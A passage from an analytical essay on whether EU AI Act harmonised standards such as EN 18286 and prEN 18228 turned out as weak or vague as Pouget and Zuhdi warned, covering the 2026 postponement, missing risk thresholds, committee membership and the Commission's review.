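His warning still applies to some manufacturers. Certain EU product laws let a company assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the EU allows this only if the company has also followed standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements, because it deals with quality management, which is a separate duty on the company. If any of those requirements still lacks a cited standard in August 2028, these manufacturers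 will need an outside assessor, who will have to decide what the broad legal terms mean for each product, much as Pouget described.

Pouget did not consider that the EU might postpone the rules. In his most demanding outcome, Europe would keep its requirements and do without AI systems that could not meet them. In 2026 lawmakers instead delayed the requirements by sixteen months or a year, which let those systems stay on the market in the meantime.

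The postponement also increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old date, but under the new one a private employer can use it indefinitely without it meeting the high-risk requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

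Pouget worried that weak standards would let dangerous systems onto the market with a presumption of conformity. Systems released during the postponement won't have that presumption, but they can enter the market without passing even a weak test.

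## Whether the standards are as weak or vague as he feared

Pouget's main claim was about the quality of the standards. Fourteen months after the Lawfare article, he made it more specific in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), which compared AI standards with those for medical devices and safety-critical electronics. His coauthor, Ranj Zuhdi, is a consultant on software quality and medical device regulation.

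In the older fields, standards tie the size of a risk to specific duties. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, has four "safety integrity levels" based on how dangerous a failure would be, and a table lists the measures for each level. The European Commission's rules for medical tests are even more exact. For tests for HIV or the COVID-19 virus, the Commission specified how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to record and the passing score.

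Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing comparable for AI. They cited a study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, which assessed eight promising AI standards and rated them all middling or poor on maturity and detail. One transparency standard, IEEE 7001, defines five measurable levels but doesn't link them to risk, so a company can tell which level it has reached without knowing which one it needs.

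The gap was widest for fundamental rights. Manufacturers usually rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, then compare the result with a policy on which risks are acceptable. That works for injuries, but no agreed scale exists for the severity of discrimination or a loss of privacy. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard-setters were reluctant to set thresholds because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

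Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the European Commission to consider setting thresholds. For a system that evaluates people for jobs, for example, it could require further investigation if scores consistently differ by 20 percent between protected groups, such as men and women. The threshold might be much lower for access to medical services. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, which it would have needed to give such thresholds the legal weight of a standard.

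This comparison suggests that the AI Act's standards can be judged in practice by whether they specify what a company should measure and what result is good enough.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that Article 17 requires of a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, not customer satisfaction.

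In the October 2025 draft, on the website of the Greek standards body ELOT, a provider has to:

1. identify the legal requirements that apply to its system;
2. translate them into explicit features of the system, including its accuracy, robustness and human oversight, that someone can verify;
3. write test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results;
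4. run the tests, keep the evidence and deal with any problems;
5. monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

The published text may differ in places, because national bodies had twelve weeks to comment on this draft.

These duties are specific enough for an auditor to check whether a test plan exists, whether it contains limits and whether the company kept the results. Smith writes that the standard may not leave room for arbitrary decisions, such as letting a provider choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped write the standard. In a CEN-CENELEC notice, it welcomed the standard for turning legal requirements into processes "which can be verified".

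But the provider chooses the numerical limits. Suppose two companies sell hiring tools, and one investigates when men's and women's scores differ by 5 percent, the other only at 20 percent. Both could have complete plans, reproducible tests and full records. The draft requires test plans to follow best practice, so an auditor could challenge an extreme limit, but only where an accepted practice exists. Providers "should consider" consulting affected groups about fundamental rights, which in a standard is a recommendation and not a duty.

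A standard of this kind also cannot settle whether anyone can test accuracy or robustness properly. It governs whether a company plans its tests, runs them and acts on the results. A company could follow every clause and still use tests that fail to detect that an image classifier relies on the background of a photograph.

EN 18286 therefore isn't evidence for or against Pouget's argument about neural networks. It also can't lead authorities to presume that dangerous systems are safe, which was the harm he feared most, because its legal benefit covers only quality management. That risk depends on the standards for the AI systems themselves.

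### The unfinished drafts

The public can't read most of these drafts while experts are working on them, because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. Once a draft reaches enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and some national bodies sell copies. A standard becomes part of EU law after the Commission cites it, and under a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice the Commission then has to disclose it. For the unfinished standards, the free evidence is mainly titles and short statements of scope.

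The clearest evidence comes from the draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, which went to enquiry in May 2026. It describes a process for identifying hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope statement in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body.

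This looks like the gap that Pouget and Zuhdi described, though it isn't unique to AI. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires objective criteria and lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. But a device maker can draw on clinical literature, long-established practice and, for some products, official pass marks. A company that sells a hiring tool has much less to go on when it decides how much discrimination risk is acceptable.

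The drafters seem to rely on judgement rather than measurement for fundamental rights. The October 2025 quality draft reproduces a definition from prEN 18228, with a note on how a provider might verify that it has dealt with risks to those rights. The options include consulting the people affected and the bodies that enforce the rights, testing under real conditions, and having independent experts review the system. These are sensible checks, but two competent panels could reach different conclusions about the same system.

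The committee's plans for accuracy and robustness are less clear, partly because the catalogues disagree. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-2, a project begun in May 2025, as covering both subjects. DIN dates its edition January 2027. Luxembourg's list of July 2026 uses the same number for transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate draft, prEN 18229-4. The committee probably split or renumbered the document. Luxembourg's list had no draft on robustness, but the DIN entry shows that the committee had at least started on one.

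DIN describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Horizontal requirements apply across sectors, so they are unlikely to include a single pass mark for accuracy. Such a mark would make little sense, because an error rate that is harmless in a system for sorting spare parts could be lethal in one that detects tumours. Pouget and Zuhdi had recommended standards specific to the technology, the learning method and the use. If the standard leaves the adaptation to each provider, it could be as vague as they feared, but a detailed method could narrow providers' choices considerably.

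The draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, is more specific. According to DIN, its scope includes quantitative metrics, requirements for implementing them and guidance on choosing between them. This is evidence against the strongest version of Pouget's claim, because the committee has found something technical to standardise for at least one family of neural networks. However, DIN's description doesn't mention minimum scores, and a well-defined metric can still miss a fault that nobody thought to look for.

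Even less is public about the two drafts on data. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* gives the title of prEN 18283 as "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". "Measures" could mean metrics or countermeasures, and the title doesn't show whether the draft limits how much bias a system may have. The available descriptions of prEN 18284, on datasets, don't show whether it sets numerical requirements.

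### Partial coverage and expert judgement

There is some evidence that the early drafts were too vague. In their February 2025 review, Commission officials listed the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements among the main problems. The Commission didn't say whether it wanted more detail or less, but more seems likely because its criteria call for clear requirements and reproducible tests. Later drafts may not have the same problem.

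Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* that by November 2025 the drafters also had to weigh fuller coverage of the Act against further delay. Even standards that arrived in time might fall short of "comprehensive and practical coverage".

A standard that leaves out a legal requirement would be a nuisance for companies, but less dangerous than the weak standards Pouget warned about. The requirement still applies, and companies have to show by other means that they have met it. When a standard covers a requirement badly, authorities have to presume that a company that follows it complies. A committee that can't agree on a good test for robustness would therefore do less harm by leaving the test out than by including a poor one.

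There is also a good case for standards that prescribe a process and leave the rest to experts. High-risk AI includes exam scoring, credit decisions and parts of medical devices, and a threshold that suits one would be wrong for another. Fixed tests become outdated quickly, and companies can learn to pass them without making their systems safer.

Pouget and Zuhdi supplied some of the best evidence for this view. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU product rules, although no standard covered AI in medical devices. Regulators could judge most of them because each had a narrow purpose and well-defined training data. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore recommended that the EU invest in AI experts for its authorities and notified bodies in case precise standards proved too difficult.

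This argument is weaker for the systems in Annex III. Process standards work best when somebody other than the provider makes the judgements, but Smith notes that most providers of these systems can assess themselves, and that outside assessment is mainly for biometric identification. A company that sells a hiring tool could therefore set its own limit for acceptable bias, test against it and declare that the tool complies. An outside expert might see the file only if a market surveillance authority asked for it later.

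The argument is also weaker for products built on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models lack the narrow purpose and closed dataset that let regulators assess the earlier medical devices. A company that adapts one may know little about its training data. The quality draft requires procedures to ensure that suppliers' components and data meet the relevant requirements, but these procedures can't make up for information the supplier doesn't share.

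### Who sits in the committee

Pouget thought weak standards were most likely if the EU left the work to organisations in which industry has a strong voice. The available counts differ on how strong that voice is. Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of the participants as coming from companies and consultancies. But a task group within JTC 21 surveyed the experts in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

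Both counts could be accurate. The first covers only people the investigators could identify, and the second presumably covers only those who replied to the questionnaire. An independent consultant might also count as industry in one but not in the other. The counts are hard to check because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the membership list there doesn't show who employs each expert. A code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

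Headcounts are a poor guide to influence because only a few members do most of the writing. The convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Their involvement makes control by a few large technology companies less likely, although small firms that sell AI also benefit from rules that are cheap to follow.

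The best-documented attempt at influence, the push for ISO/IEC 42001, failed when the Commission ruled that standard unsuitable for Article 17.

The missing thresholds are not good evidence of capture either. Companies presumably prefer to set their own limits, but ANEC and European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, also opposed leaving such decisions to a standards committee and wanted them made through the democratic process. The committee declined to set thresholds and the Commission has not set any, so the choice has passed to the companies, which is probably not what the two groups wanted.

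Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint led to a fourteen-month inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. On 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration by the Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. She also noted the Commission's work to bring in more civil society groups.

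Anjinho was less satisfied with the secrecy, so she asked for more openness in a request that the European Ombudsman announced two days later. The Commission had argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might require releasing such documents.

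Her decision counts against the idea that the EU simply handed the work to industry. But it is only indirect evidence about the quality of the standards, because she investigated how the Commission supervises the process, not whether a test for robustness works.

### The Commission's own review

Pouget's guess that hired consultants would check the drafts was reasonable, because the Commission had used them for other laws. Drafts were often rejected under that system. For the AI Act, the Commission instead relies on its own AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems early but don't write the text.

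This arrangement should prevent some of the repeated rejections that Pouget imagined. But it also means that the institution that advised the drafters later judges their work, while under pressure to have standards ready before the rules apply. That gives it more reason to be lenient than an outside consultant would have had.

The officials use the checklist written for the consultants. Under it, requirements must be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and tests must be reproducible and show compliance in a way that can be objectively verified. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

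EN 18286 was an unusual first case for this checklist. The October draft had to include whole clauses on staff competence and resources because Article 17 regulates the company. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 is therefore weak evidence of how strictly it will treat the standards on accuracy and robustness. If the Commission applies the criterion on arbitrary choices literally, a standard that lets each provider pick its own pass mark could have trouble meeting it.

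The Commission has said it will reconsider common specifications if it rejects a standard. If it approves a weak one, the European Parliament or a member state can file a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.
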